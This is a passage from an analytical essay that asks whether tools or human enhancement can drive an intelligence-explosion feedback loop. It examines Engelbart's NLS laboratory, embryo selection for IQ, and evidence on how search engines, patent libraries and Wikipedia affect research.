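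The feedback is easiest to see in the programming tools. The group wrote Tree Meta, a program that produces translators for new programming languages, and used it to make a translator for a language for describing how NLS should respond to each user action. The translator turned this description into a working version of NLS. Since the description was an ordinary NLS file, a programmer could use NLS to edit it, compile it, and then work with the resulting version of NLS. So premise 2 held here in at least a weak form.

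Engelbart and English wrote that they could think out and make such changes "very quickly", but they did not say how quickly, or how long the same changes had taken with earlier tools. Their measurements showed that the mouse was faster and more accurate for pointing than the light pen and the joystick, and that people needed about five hours of practice before the handset was worth using. These results are evidence of uplift on single operations, but the gain, k, remains unknown.

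Records of the group's output would also have needed careful interpretation, because its inputs were growing. In 1962 Engelbart planned for four to six people. Bardini and Friedewald (2002), in *Chronicle of the Death of a Laboratory*, count about 30 by 1969 and describe growing military funding after 1963. The Computer History Museum puts the peak at 50. The software had also run on three earlier computers in five years.

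On 9 December 1968 Engelbart and his team showed their working system to about a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. The audience saw a mouse, linked text and video conferencing, most of them for the first time. According to the Doug Engelbart Institute's *The Engelbart Archive*, the laboratory had most of these inventions in full use by the mid to late 1960s.

### How the laboratory came apart

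Engelbart next wanted more people to use NLS. In 1967 he had volunteered the laboratory to run the information centre for the ARPANET, the military-funded network from which the internet later grew. The network's users were mostly computer professionals, and he intended to get them to use NLS. According to Bardini and Friedewald, his staff disliked the decision, and those users mostly wanted a reference library.

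In 1970 and 1971 several veterans, including William English, left for Xerox's new research centre in Palo Alto, which later led the development of personal computing. Those who stayed filed more than 30,000 entries in five years in the NLS Journal, a permanent archive of messages and documents. Almost nobody outside the laboratory used it, because other sites already had simpler mail programs. In 1972 Engelbart required all staff to attend weekly discussion groups on personal and organisational development. Staff used the discussions to complain about unclear goals and his leadership, and some turned to a commercial self-awareness course, which deepened the conflicts.

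Richard Watson, one of the laboratory's managers, wrote in an internal memo of October 1973 that because the information centre had to run on NLS, its staff often saw the network's needs in NLS terms and sometimes misjudged them. This is a general risk of bootstrapping. A group that builds tools for itself gets fast, honest feedback, but from people whose needs and habits the tools already fit.

The group's own handset may be an example of an early mistake that years of daily use did not correct. The programmer Kragen Sitaker (2018) points out in *Commentaries on reading Engelbart's "Augmenting Human Intellect"* that the 1962 report imagined a handset user entering about 180 words a minute with the help of abbreviations, while anecdotes put the real handset at around 50. Court stenographers regularly exceed 180 on a different keyboard, yet Engelbart kept his own design for decades. These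 are one reader's notes, and the speeds are hearsay.

Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team dispersed. Hanson's *Friendly Teams* (2008) concludes that the team's tools did not seem to have made it radically productive, even at improving those tools. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have changed the outcome. He argued that a good tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that the small ones usually build up across a large community of builders and users. He gave no productivity figures, so his conclusion rests on the absence of any visible burst of progress.

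### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky agreed that the laboratory could not have outgrown the world, and he tried to explain why in a post called *Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive*. He made up the numbers in the post to illustrate how a gain can shrink as it passes around the loop, and he measured nothing at the laboratory.

He starts with the optimising compiler, which gains speed only once when its developers run it on its own code. In an earlier post he had worked through an exception, a compiler that normally runs out of time before it has tried every optimisation. A faster version would try more of them. If the first pass makes it 20% faster, later passes bring the total to 24%, then 24.8%, levelling off at 25%. This is a real feedback loop, with k at 0.2, but it adds only five percentage points to the original gain.

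Hanson had asked whether Yudkowsky really thought that an office worker with modern computer tools was only 10% more productive than one with the tools of 1950, even at making better computer tools. Yudkowsky answered that we could learn little from even a 50% gain in office work, because what matters is whether the gain leads to tools that produce further gains. This is a good answer about office work in general, but a weaker one about making better tools. A programmer with a compiler, an editor and a debugger surely makes new software much faster than one who writes machine code by hand, and the next round of tools consists of software.

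Yudkowsky's better argument is about hidden labour, and his example is writing. Engelbart was right that cutting and pasting on a screen beats retyping a page. But suppose he overestimated tenfold the share of a writer's intellectual effort that goes into using a typewriter. Most of the effort would then go into finding good sentences and arguments, often away from the desk, which the computer would not help with. An expected improvement of 20% would be only 2%. The same applies to inventing new uses for computers, so the gain that could feed back into further invention would be small even if the office looked much busier.

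The factor of ten is a guess, and Yudkowsky admitted that he was reading heavily between the lines of a single paper by Engelbart. Licklider's belief that routine work filled most of his hours counts against Yudkowsky's account, but a comparison in Sitaker's notes fits it. In 2018 Sitaker's laptop could multiply about 2.5 million times as fast as Stretch, the IBM supercomputer of Engelbart's day. He could write a Tetris game in three or four hours and count the most common words of English in four minutes. But he still worked out new ideas mostly with typed notes, pencil and paper, much as he would have in 1962, though he could revise more easily and look things up faster.

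Better tools can even lead people to misdirect their effort. A science-fiction author told Yudkowsky that he had gone back to a typewriter because the word processor tempted him to polish everything. Engelbart had expected easy revision to produce better-organised thought, and Yudkowsky acknowledged that Engelbart's carefully trained users might have avoided this problem.

He then turned to the size of the team. Suppose a group's tools make it 50% more productive, this improvement yields another 10%, and that yields 1%. Together, the three gains make the group about 1.67 times as productive. If the rest of the world has a thousand times as many people, the group still does less than 0.2% as much work as everyone else. The second gain is 0.2 times the first and the third is only 0.1 times the second, so further rounds would add almost nothing.

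A small group also gets most of its progress from other people. If it creates 1% of the progress it uses, a 50% improvement in its own work speeds up its total progress by 0.5%. Yudkowsky compared this to a uranium pile in which only 1% of the uranium could take part in the chain reaction. Engelbart and English's paper shows how much the laboratory depended on outsiders. The group made its own compilers and much of the circuitry connecting its screens, but it bought the computer, disk and display generators from manufacturers, and chose the disk to match the file-handling software a Berkeley project was developing.

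The figure could be higher than 0.5%, because a group that became a hundred times as productive would roughly double its total progress. But that assumes the group's own work can replace the work of others, and no number of better text editors can replace a faster chip. Yudkowsky thought that Engelbart would not have kept k above 1 even with his own chip factory and power station, because he did not believe that using computers to make computers gives enough of an advantage. Yudkowsky gave no estimate of k for that case.

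Ordinary inefficiencies also outweigh gains as small as 0.5%. Yudkowsky remarked that companies and universities routinely put obstacles in front of their scientists that waste more than 10% of their potential. At Engelbart's laboratory, for example, compulsory discussion groups took at least two hours a week, or 5% of a forty-hour week, which is ten times the 0.5% gain and more than twice the 2% one.

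### Is civilisation the loop?

Some readers disputed that Engelbart had failed. A commenter called luzr replied to Yudkowsky that the UberTool exists and is the whole computing infrastructure, including the internet and Google. Engineers could not design the next processor without the current one, and the debate depended on a blog that readers had found through a search engine. On this view, civilisation may already have passed the critical point without people noticing, because they are inside the process.

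Tim Tyler develops the same idea in *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now*. Good defined his explosion in terms of an ultraintelligent machine, but Tyler thinks it requires only an intelligent system that can modify its own algorithm. Networks of people and machines already do this. Programmers once managed every byte of memory themselves but now leave that to compilers and other software. Tyler expects machines to take over the rest of the work one area at a time, with people reviewing the machines' code less often as they come to trust it. He therefore doubts that progress will suddenly jump when people are no longer involved.

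This is a fair description of how people develop computers, and Yudkowsky accepted much of it. He agreed that programmers use one language to write another and that the process was beginning to look repeatable, but he objected to calling it an explosion. In his account, the mouse spread worldwide through "a broad slow cascade" that mixed into ordinary economic growth. No company or country kept a lead in computing and compounded it. He also proposed keeping the word "foom" for things that go very fast relative to themselves. His reason was that humanity is exploding relative to the rest of the biosphere, but its growth doesn't seem absurdly fast to humans.

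One commenter saw a drawback in the rule, because the explosion would always seem a dozen doublings away to anyone speeding up along with it. Another replied that people would not be speeding up with it. That reply works for an AI that leaves people behind but not for augmentation, because augmented people speed up along with their tools. Under Yudkowsky's rule, a loop of people and computers might never count as an explosion to those in it, however fast it looked from outside.

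It's safer to compare progress with the inputs that produce it. By this standard, Tyler and luzr have shown that civilisation contains a feedback loop, since computers help people build computers, but not that the loop is a runaway one. Tyler's definition would include even a system with k at 0.01. The computer industry also grew from a few laboratories to what Yudkowsky called "thousands and millions of engineers", and this larger workforce could account for much of the acceleration that Tyler and luzr attribute to the tools.

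Tyler has one striking piece of evidence for acceleration over the very long run. He quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated that the largest nervous systems had doubled in size about every fifteen million years since the Cambrian explosion, while robot controllers double in processing power every year or two. But size and processing power are different quantities, and the cause of the growth changed from natural selection to engineering. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether engineering itself speeds up as its tools improve.

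### Why so few people took up the tools

Besides hidden labour, another possible explanation of what happened to Engelbart's programme is that his system took more practice than most people wanted to put in. Alan Kay, a leading researcher at the Xerox centre, said that Engelbart was trying to make a violin, and that most people don't want to learn the violin. Engelbart cared more about whether a system rewarded years of practice than about whether a beginner could use it at once. Most buyers care more about being able to use a system at once, as they do with cameras.

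*Explaining The Neglect of Doug Engelbart's Vision*, an essay on the Macroresilience blog, accepts Kay's explanation for the mass market but asks why professionals, whose living depends on skill, did not learn to use Engelbart's tools. Its author, who writes as Ashwin, answers that employers care about the performance of the whole system rather than the skill of the person operating it. They can often improve that performance by making the machine smarter and hiring less skilled operators, who cost less and are easier to replace. Ashwin had watched investment banks move the knowledge needed to price and trade derivatives from traders into software. If most firms behave this way, money goes to automation, and the market for tools that make people smarter stays small.

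Gene Golovchinsky, a reader of the essay, replied that a demanding job doesn't require a demanding interface. A pilot needs unobtrusive controls because flying is hard. This weakens the idea that Engelbart's tools had to be difficult in order to be powerful.

Kay's and Ashwin's explanations concern the spread of the tools, so we can't infer much from them about the people who had already learned to use them. Engelbart's own staff had learned, and Hanson's complaint was that they didn't work much faster afterwards. Programmers, whose speed matters most for premise 2, are also less reluctant than most users to learn difficult tools. Many still prefer Emacs, a text editor that takes a long time to master.

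Slow adoption could still have held back the loop indirectly. If Hanson is right that good tools depend on thousands of small insights from a large community, a system with a few dozen regular users would improve slowly, however able those users were. Sitaker estimates that even the beginnings of Engelbart's innovations took 20 years to reach office workers, and that society took 40 to adopt them broadly. A cycle of improvement that depends on adoption by the wider public may therefore take decades, while one inside the laboratory could take days.

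### How much one laboratory can settle

The case supports the weak form of premise 2, because NLS helped its makers change NLS. The laboratory's later collapse doesn't alter that. How much NLS helped is unknown, because nobody compared the group with a similar one that used ordinary tools or recorded how long it took to add a comparable feature in successive years.

The evidence on premise 3 is thinner. The group went through several rounds of tools in the 1960s, so improvement did repeat, but its growing staff and newer computers could have driven each round. Then, within a few years, the veterans left, the funding fell and the staff quarrelled. A loop with k at 0.2 would have faded at about that time, but one with a much higher k might have looked the same, because people who lose their colleagues and their sponsor stop improving their tools however large the gain.

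The case counts against the strongest form of the idea, in which a small team with the right insight races ahead before ordinary problems can slow it down. Engelbart had the insight, a head start of many years, able colleagues and a sponsor, but his team did not race ahead in this way. If k had been well above 1 and each round had taken only weeks or months, the team's lead should have become obvious before 1970. The record fits better with a k near or below 1, rounds that took several years, or a k that began high and fell as the easy improvements ran out.

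Yudkowsky doubted that better management would have freed the laboratory from its main limit, which was that its tools could not produce more people like Engelbart. He cited the shutdown menu in Microsoft's Windows Vista, a minor feature that took 43 people more than a year and came out mediocre, even though they all had computers, mice and networks far beyond anything in the 1968 demonstration. He argued that no software yet written could turn an average user into an Engelbart, and that doing so would very probably require rewiring the brain.

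## Enhancing the brain instead of its tools

If hidden labour limits what better tools can do, the obvious remedy is to improve the brain that does that labour. A participant in *SRG 4*, an online reading-group session on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, rewrote Good's argument this way. They replaced the machine with an "ultraintelligent person" who is better than everyone else at everything and could produce even better people.

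Other participants saw problems. One pointed out that nobody, however brilliant, has time to become an expert in every field. Another imagined an ultraintelligent wasp that outdoes all other wasps at everything and still can't build a simple computer. A large group of enhanced researchers could get around the first problem by dividing up the fields. The wasp objection is harder to answer, because people enhanced far beyond everyone else might still not be intelligent enough to make the next improvement. How far enhancement could sustain a feedback loop depends on how much each round adds to intelligence and how long it takes.

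### Choosing among embryos

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) often gives a couple more embryos than they will use. A laboratory can take a few cells from each embryo, read the DNA and calculate a polygenic score, which adds up the tiny estimated effects of thousands of genetic variants on a trait. Doctors then implant the embryo with the highest score first. Companies already sell this service to IVF patients under very little regulation, according to *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* (Martschenko and Trejo, 2026).

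*Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) gives the best-known estimate of how much embryo selection could raise intelligence. It assumes a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points among one couple's embryos, compared with 15 in the general population. On that assumption, *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) reports, the best of ten embryos would average 11.5 points more than one picked at random. The same arithmetic gives 4.2 points for the best of two, 18.8 for the best of a hundred and 24.3 for the best of a thousand. Returns fall quickly because each extra embryo is less likely to beat the best one so far.

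These figures assume a very good score. As *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* explains, the gain depends on how much siblings vary genetically and how accurately the score predicts the differences between them. Roughly,

gain in IQ points = 15 × 0.71 × r × e.

Here 15 is the standard deviation of IQ in the population, and 0.71 adjusts for siblings' scores varying less than strangers' scores. The term r is how accurately the score predicts differences between siblings, and e is how far above average the best embryo's score is expected to be, in standard deviations (1.54 for the best of ten). To get Shulman and Bostrom's 11.5 points, r has to be about 0.71.

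Researchers have since measured r, and it is much lower. Lin, Procopio and colleagues (2025) studied twins born in England and Wales in *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs for Intelligence, Cognitive Abilities*. The score's accuracy for general cognitive ability was 0.30 among unrelated young adults, but only 0.15 between non-identical twins, who are as genetically different as ordinary siblings. Among unrelated people, the score also reflects differences between families, such as social class, that correlate with certain genes. Embryos from one couple have the same family, so this part of the prediction doesn't help choose between them.

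*Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026) reports a newer score that does better, with an r of 0.355 for 4,642 pairs of siblings in UK Biobank, a large British health study. The cognitive test had only 13 questions, and correcting for its unreliability raises r to about 0.45. But the score belongs to a commercial product, and its makers withheld details of how they built it. One reviewer recommended rejecting the paper for that reason, and the editor who accepted it acknowledged that outsiders can't verify the predictions. The score also predicts less well for people of non-European ancestry.

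| Embryos to choose from | Gain if r = 0.71 (assumed in 2014) | Gain if r = 0.355 (commercial score, 2026) | Gain if r = 0.15 (British twins, 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 points | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 8.7 | 4.4 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 11.5 | 5.8 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 18.8 | 9.4 | 4.0 |
| 1,000 | 24.3 | 12.2 | 5.2 |

Even the lower figures are optimistic for real patients, who typically have about five embryos. The best one may not survive freezing, or may fail to implant. Gwern Branwen's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis, estimates that choosing among ten embryos with the best score of 2016 would gain about 3 points. When Branwen modelled two groups of IVF patients using their actual egg counts and losses, the gain fell to 0.4 points in one group and 0.7 in the other.

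### Twenty-five years a turn

A child selected as an embryo in 2026 will probably begin doing research in about 2051. If every couple in a country used IVF and chose the best of ten embryos with the 2026 score, average IQ would rise by 5.8 points in 25 years, or 2.3 points a decade. For much of the twentieth century, average test scores rose by about 3 points a decade without selection, which is known as the Flynn effect. Psychologists still disagree about its causes and how much of it reflects better reasoning, but it shows that scores can rise at about this pace for decades without an intelligence explosion.

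Shulman and Bostrom didn't expect ordinary embryo selection to cause an intelligence explosion either. In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, they predicted "significant (but likely not drastic)" effects over 50 years, though larger effects could build up over several generations.

This kind of build-up becomes a feedback loop only if the selected people improve the method of selection. If parents in each generation simply choose the best of ten embryos, each generation gains roughly the same number of points, whether or not the previous generation's children became geneticists. Those children could build more accurate scores, but raising r from 0.355 to 0.71 would double the gain only once, and there is little room above that because genes account for only part of the differences between people. They could also find ways to make more embryos, but the returns from that fall even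 faster.

The long generation time would keep the loop slow even if its gain were high. If each generation of researchers were twice as productive as the one before, which is far more than anyone expects from a few IQ points, productivity would double every 25 years. That is growth of 2.8% a year, about the pace of ordinary economic growth. If the improvement itself grew, so that productivity doubled in the first generation, quadrupled in the second and rose eightfold in the third, annual growth would be 2.8%, then 5.7%, then 8.7%. This would be a runaway loop, but the third generation would not end until 2101.

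### Breeding in the laboratory

The usual reply is that selection doesn't have to wait for anyone to grow up. Shulman and Bostrom described a procedure called iterated embryo selection, which *Choose the best of your virtual children* quotes. A laboratory would:

1. choose the embryos with the best scores;
2. take stem cells from them and turn these into sperm and eggs, in six months or less;
3. cross the new sperm and eggs to make new embryos;
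4. repeat until large genetic changes have built up.

The bioethicist Sparrow (2013) called much the same process "in vitro eugenics". Ten rounds at six months each would take five years instead of 250. If every round added as much as the first, choosing the best of ten each time would yield a total of 24 points with the accuracy Lin and colleagues found, 58 with the 2026 score and 115 on Shulman and Bostrom's assumption. The real totals would be lower, because each round uses up some of the genetic variation the next one needs. Nobody knows whether a score that works within the normal range would also work far outside it.

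The main technical obstacle, according to *Iterated embryo selection*, is making sperm and eggs from stem cells. One laboratory has produced live mice by fertilising natural eggs with sperm-like cells made this way. When Branwen wrote, he considered the full human procedure distant. He compared it to human cloning, which people expected long ago but which, as far as anyone knows, has never happened. Parents might not want the procedure anyway, because the child could be only distantly related to them.

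Even if laboratory breeding works, the final embryos still have to become babies, go to school and learn a science. With five years of breeding and 25 of growing up, each turn of the loop would take 30 years, and even instantaneous breeding would only reduce that to 25. The gain from each turn would be much larger, but people would take just as long to grow up. Cloning, gene editing and building genomes from scratch have the same limitation. Bostrom has pointed out that machines don't, because each copy of a machine intelligence could start out fully developed, with everything its predecessors had learned.

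A single very large increase in human intelligence might be enough to change the world. The summary of Bostrom's book in *SRG 4* includes the possibility of a population whose average member is more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived. Instead of spending another 30 years breeding successors, such people could work on something that improves faster, such as software, and the feedback loop would then run through their tools.

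### Drugs and implants for adults

A drug or implant that improved reasoning in adults would remove the 25-year wait, since people already doing research could use it within weeks. According to *SRG 4*, Bostrom thought drugs were probably not very promising. The session's organiser noticed that quite a few had looked promising at some point and then received little further study. One possible reason is publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish successes and omit failures. Branwen told the organiser that he wouldn't be surprised if creatine, a common supplement, gave ordinary people 3 extra IQ points. That guess is only about half the gain from using the 2026 score to choose the best of ten embryos.

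Even a drug that raised test scores might not improve the underlying reasoning. Suppose someone has to pick the most valuable set of items that fits under a weight limit, and there are too many combinations to check one by one. A drug that kept them alert for longer would let them try more combinations, but it would improve their reasoning only if it also gave them a better idea of which ones to try.

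Implanted brain-computer interfaces have eased the symptoms of Parkinson's disease, let patients control robot arms and let people with almost total paralysis communicate. These gains are enormous for the patients, but they restore abilities that healthy people already have.

Bostrom doubted, for several reasons, that implants would do much for healthy people. Surgery carries serious health risks, which may be acceptable when treating a patient but probably aren't when enhancing a healthy person. Eyes, ears and hands already carry information in and out of the brain so well that it is hard for an implant to do better, and the slow step is probably inside the brain. He also thought that people couldn't download knowledge directly from one brain to another, because each brain stores concepts in its own way.

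None of this shows a healthy person reasoning better about a hard problem. Drugs and implants would make each round of enhancement short enough for a fast feedback loop, but there is no loop unless they improve reasoning. Embryo selection offers a more credible gain, but takes decades to deliver it.

### People first, or machines first?

Bostrom compared these routes with AI and with emulating a brain on a computer. He thought biological enhancement would probably succeed eventually, after enough gradual progress in existing techniques, and that brain-computer interfaces were unlikely to produce superintelligence. He still expected machines to surpass enhanced brains, writing in The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* that the ultimate limits of information processing in machines far exceed those of any biological brain, however enhanced. Enhancement wouldn't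 help people keep up, because more intelligent people would make faster progress in computer science and machines would overtake them sooner.

Under the heading "Competent humans first, please", he still wanted enhancement to come before machine intelligence. He thought its arrival would go better if more capable people oversaw it, even if enhancement made it come somewhat earlier. This argument requires only one round of enhancement, completed in time, rather than a runaway loop.

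*Biological superintelligence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, presents the creation of superintelligent people as a neglected approach to AI safety. This approach would work only if these people arrived before artificial general intelligence. The post suggests that AI systems well short of that level might speed up the biology, if AI advances slowly and smoothly enough to leave time.

One participant in the reading group objected that more intelligent people can also come up with more dangerous ideas, so it isn't clear that enhancing people's intelligence would reduce the risk. Timing is the more immediate problem, because faster biology would shorten the laboratory work but not childhood. In 2014 Bostrom cited a survey in which AI researchers gave even odds of human-level machine intelligence by 2050. A person selected as an embryo in 2026 would start work around 2051.

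## Search engines and digital libraries

Retrieval, the work of finding and fetching recorded knowledge, is the favourite example of an augmentation loop for two reasons. First, people can use a better search engine at once, whereas a selected embryo needs 25 years to become a researcher. Second, almost every paper, patent and program uses results that someone else published, so people who find those results sooner should produce new ones sooner. Some of these people make search engines. An engineer improving the ranking of results looks up papers on ranking and searches for the error message when her program fails, quite possibly with the search engine she is trying to improve.

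Vinge gave an early example of this kind in his 1993 essay. He thought the computer systems of his day would break down under their own complexity if the people who ran them couldn't help one another on Usenet, a worldwide set of online discussion groups. In this example, the network helps the people who keep it running. But Vinge gave this as an impression, without data, and it doesn't show that the network helped people build better computers.

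### How much of research is searching?

Faster retrieval can only save the time people spend on retrieval. In 1957 Licklider looked for a study of how scientists and engineers spend their thinking time, similar to factories' time-and-motion studies of manual work. He found none, so he recorded how he spent his own time that spring and summer. Record-keeping soon became his main activity, so he had to record less detail.

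J. C. R. Licklider reported that about 85% of his "thinking" time went into "getting into a position to think", to make a decision or to learn something he needed to know. He spent much more time finding or obtaining information than digesting it.

However, the 85% also includes calculating, plotting graphs and teaching an assistant how to plot them, and Licklider gave no separate figure for searching. In one case he wanted to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech through noise. No two experimenters had defined the ratio of speech to noise in the same way, so he spent several hours converting their data. Once the figures were comparable, he saw what he needed within seconds. A search engine would have found the six experiments sooner, but he would still have had to convert the data.

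He also knew that one person was too small a sample, and wrote that he hoped his working habits were not typical but feared they were. The count is still useful as a description of how one able researcher worked before he had a computer to help him, but we can't use it to infer how researchers divide their time now that software does much of the calculating and plotting.

### Seven minutes instead of twenty-two

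In *A Day without a Search Engine*, Chen, Jeon and Kim (2010) of the University of Michigan measured how much time a search engine saves per question. They started with a random sample of queries that people in the United States had typed into a major search engine on 6 May 2009. They removed queries that only made sense online, such as attempts to reach a particular website or download a file, and had graduate students turn the rest into full questions. This left 305 questions.

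Half of the 244 participants searched while the other half watched and kept logs. Each searcher got five questions and used either the web in a laboratory or the university library without web access. The library group could look through the shelves and the reference room and ask a librarian for help twice per session. The researchers paid searchers by the quality of their answers so that nobody gained by giving up early.

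Web searchers found answers to 99.7% of the questions, and library searchers found answers to 90.2%. On the 275 questions that both groups answered, web searchers took 7 minutes on average and library searchers took 22, not counting the walk to the library.

The questions came from a search engine's records, so people already expected a search engine to answer them. When Chen, Jeon and Kim (2013) published the experiment, they added questions that people had sent to the Internet Public Library, an online reference service staffed by librarians. These took 9 minutes to answer on the web and 19 in the library, so the web's speed advantage fell from about threefold to twofold. Raters judged the library's sources for these questions to be better overall. On questions with a single factual answer, web searchers were right 66% of the time, compared with 43% for library searchers.

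A Google research award partly funded the work, but the comparison is simple enough that this probably matters little. A bigger limitation is that most of the questions were everyday ones that somebody had already answered. Researchers often need to find out something harder, such as whether anyone has tried a certain experiment, and may not know the words other fields use for it.

The bottleneck formula shows how much such a saving speeds up research as a whole. If a researcher spends 20% of her time on retrieval, cutting every search from 22 minutes to 7 makes her about 1.16 times as fast. Retrieval that took no time would make her 1.25 times as fast. If retrieval took 85% of her time, these figures would be 2.4 and 6.7. Licklider's 85% also included calculating and plotting, so a tool would have to speed those up as well to give him the same speedups.

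| Share of research time spent on retrieval | Speed with web search instead of a library | Speed with instant retrieval | Most that improvements after web search can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.04 times | 1.05 times | 2% |
| 20% | 1.16 | 1.25 | 8% |
| 50% | 1.5 | 2 | 32% |
| 85% | 2.4 | 6.7 | 180% |

The last column matters most for a feedback loop. At a share of 20%, web search has already delivered most of the possible gain, and all later search engines combined can add at most 8% more.

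This calculation assumes that the researcher asks the same questions as before, only faster, and Licklider's experience suggests that she wouldn't. He admitted that clerical effort, more than intellectual ability, had determined "to an embarrassingly great extent" what he attempted. A researcher might not check a hunch if it takes 22 minutes, but might if it takes 7, and find that it leads somewhere. Measuring minutes per question misses such gains, so economists have looked at what people discover before and after they get better access to earlier work.

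### Patents near a library

Before the internet, an inventor who wanted to search the full text of American patents had to visit the Patent Office in the Washington area or one of the few libraries that held copies. There were 20 of these libraries in 1975. The Patent Office then began to add more, and by 1997 every state had at least one. The new ones were existing libraries that agreed to house 20 years of patents and train staff to help people search them.

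Furman, Nagler and Watzinger (2021), in *Disclosure and Subsequent Innovation*, used this expansion to measure the effect of access. They counted the patents that people living within 15 miles of each new patent library applied for, before and after it opened. They compared these counts with those around other libraries in the same state that held federal government documents but no patent collection. Patenting near the new patent libraries rose by 8 to 20% relative to the comparison areas. Their preferred estimate is 18%, or about 3.2 extra patents a year for every 100,000 people. The effect was much weaker beyond 50 miles, roughly the limit of commuting distance, and the extra patents were no lower in quality than earlier ones by the measures they used.

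Libraries had to apply for patent collections, so a librarian who foresaw a local boom in invention might have applied just before it. Furman and colleagues can't fully rule this out. But the two sets of areas patented at similar rates before the openings, and the librarian would have had to predict the year, the place and the kind of technology. Patenting rose most in chemistry, where a patent gives specific, usable information, and the extra patents contained technical words new to the area but already used elsewhere in the country. One would expect both patterns if inventors were reading patents from other places and building on them.

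This is good evidence that retrieval increases invention, which measurements of time saved cannot show. Some legal scholars have doubted that patents teach anyone anything, because lawyers write them obscurely and many inventors avoid reading them for fear of being accused of deliberate infringement. The evidence counts against that view, although the weaker effects outside chemistry give it some support.

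The case for a feedback loop depends partly on whether the gain kept growing. In an earlier draft of the study, Furman, Nagler and Watzinger (2018) report that the boost from patent libraries disappeared after the internet arrived, presumably because inventors could then read patents from anywhere. If the extra inventions had set off a strong local loop, areas with patent libraries should have kept some of their lead. The study could still have missed a nationwide loop, because a comparison between areas can't detect anything that speeds them all up together.

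### Universities on an early network

Computer networks helped researchers reach one another as well as documents. Bitnet, which began in 1981 with a link between the City University of New York and Yale, offered email, file transfer and mailing lists on thousands of subjects. It became the most widely used academic network of the 1980s.

*Restructuring Research* (Agrawal and Goldfarb, 2008) studied how Bitnet, an early computer network linking universities, affected collaboration among electrical engineers. The data, described in the pair's 2006 working paper, cover 270 American universities and seven leading journals from 1981 to 1991. Once two universities had both joined the network, the number of papers they published together rose by about 40% on average, compared with pairs in which at least one had not joined. Middle-ranking universities benefited most, largely by working with top-ranking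 ones, especially those nearby. One possible reason is that researchers divided up the work, with the richer university running expensive equipment and sending the data elsewhere for analysis.

The 40% figure refers to who worked with whom. The seven journals printed no more papers at the end of the period than at the beginning, so the study could not have detected an increase in total output. The study shows that better tools changed how engineers organised research, but not whether the engineers discovered more.

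Wernsdorf, Nagler and Watzinger (2022), in *ICT, Collaboration, and Innovation*, compared universities that had joined Bitnet, an early computer network, with universities that had not yet joined. Joining added about 0.3 university patents a year for every 100,000 people in the surrounding area. The increase came mainly from inventors who had never worked together before, and only from patents that drew on scientific papers. Total citations to the universities' patents rose, but the average patent received fewer citations and resembled existing patents more closely.

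This pattern fits the idea of diminishing returns. A new tool makes it worthwhile to do projects that were previously too much trouble, and those are likely to be less valuable than the ones people already did despite the trouble. Wernsdorf and colleagues found no effect on inventors at companies, who couldn't use Bitnet. They also cite a study by Forman and van Zeebroeck, which found that inventors at companies that did get basic internet access became no more productive.

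### An experiment with Wikipedia

Areas and universities differ in many ways that economists can't observe, so a randomised trial gives firmer evidence of cause. *Science Is Shaped by Wikipedia* (Thompson and Hanley, 2017) reports one such trial. PhD students wrote 43 articles on chemistry topics that Wikipedia lacked, most of them at the level of a first graduate course. Thompson and Hanley uploaded a randomly chosen half in January 2015 and held back the rest as a control group.

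They then compared the wording of each article with that of chemistry papers in journals from Elsevier, a large scientific publisher. Their similarity measure would be 100% for two texts that used the same words in the same proportions, and it was about 1.5% for a typical pair. Over the following months, the journals' wording became less similar to that of the articles held back, as one would expect when a science moves on to new topics. Relative to that change, similarity to the uploaded articles rose by 0.033 percentage points.

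This shift is small, but it is averaged over every chemistry paper, most of which have nothing to do with any given article. Assuming that the effect fell on the 4% of papers closest in subject, Thompson and Hanley estimate that each article influenced about 250 papers across all publishers. They chose that 4% because the effect was statistically clear there, which probably makes the estimate too high. In a second trial, 45 articles on econometrics attracted too few readers for the trial to detect an effect. The chemistry articles drew more than thirty times as many views.

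The trial shows convincingly that scientists use Wikipedia, even though only about one paper in ten thousand cites it. The trial does not show that they did better chemistry as a result. A chemist who reads a clear summary may adopt its vocabulary and cite the papers it lists, but still run the experiment she would have run anyway.

Papers listed as references in the new articles gained citations as a result. That helps readers if the articles list the best papers, but it also means that chemists who consult the same page are likely to cite the same work.

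### Does searching make researchers think alike?

In *Electronic Publication and the Narrowing of Science and Scholarship* (2008), the sociologist James Evans compared the citations in a database of 34 million articles with the dates when journals put their issues online. As more issues went online, researchers cited more recent articles, and their citations concentrated on fewer journals and articles. Evans suggested that researchers who search and follow links soon learn what their colleagues already agree on, but are less likely to come across things they weren't looking for than people who leaf through printed volumes.

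If he is right, search engines could speed up every individual search but slow discovery in the long run. Researchers would settle questions sooner, some of them wrongly, and neglected ideas would be harder to revive. φ in the growth law would fall, because each advance would leave researchers with a narrower range of starting points for the next.

Two other studies found the opposite of what one would expect from Evans's account. *The Decline in the Concentration of Citations, 1900–2007*, by Vincent Larivière, Yves Gingras and Éric Archambault (2009), found that citations were becoming more evenly spread over the papers published in each year. This held for every measure it used, including the share of papers cited at all. In *On the Shoulders of Giants*, a team led by Alex Verstak (2014) at Google, which has an interest in the result, reported that 36% of citations in 2013 went to articles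 at least ten years old, a share that had grown by more than a quarter since 1990.

Both sides could be partly right. Evans tried to isolate the effect of putting a journal online, while his critics described the whole literature, which also changed because more people were doing research and papers had longer reference lists. Online access might increase concentration while these other changes reduce it by more. Even so, the critics' evidence makes it difficult to argue that search has narrowed science overall.

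A related worry is that people who can look everything up will remember less, and so have less to think with. The psychologists Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner (2011) made this idea famous in *Google Effects on Memory*. In one experiment, people who typed trivia into a computer later recalled less of it if they believed the computer would save the text than if they believed the computer would erase it. In another, people answered hard trivia questions and then named the colour in which various words appeared. They were slower when the word had to do with computers, such as the name of a search engine, which suggested that the questions had made them think of looking up the answers.

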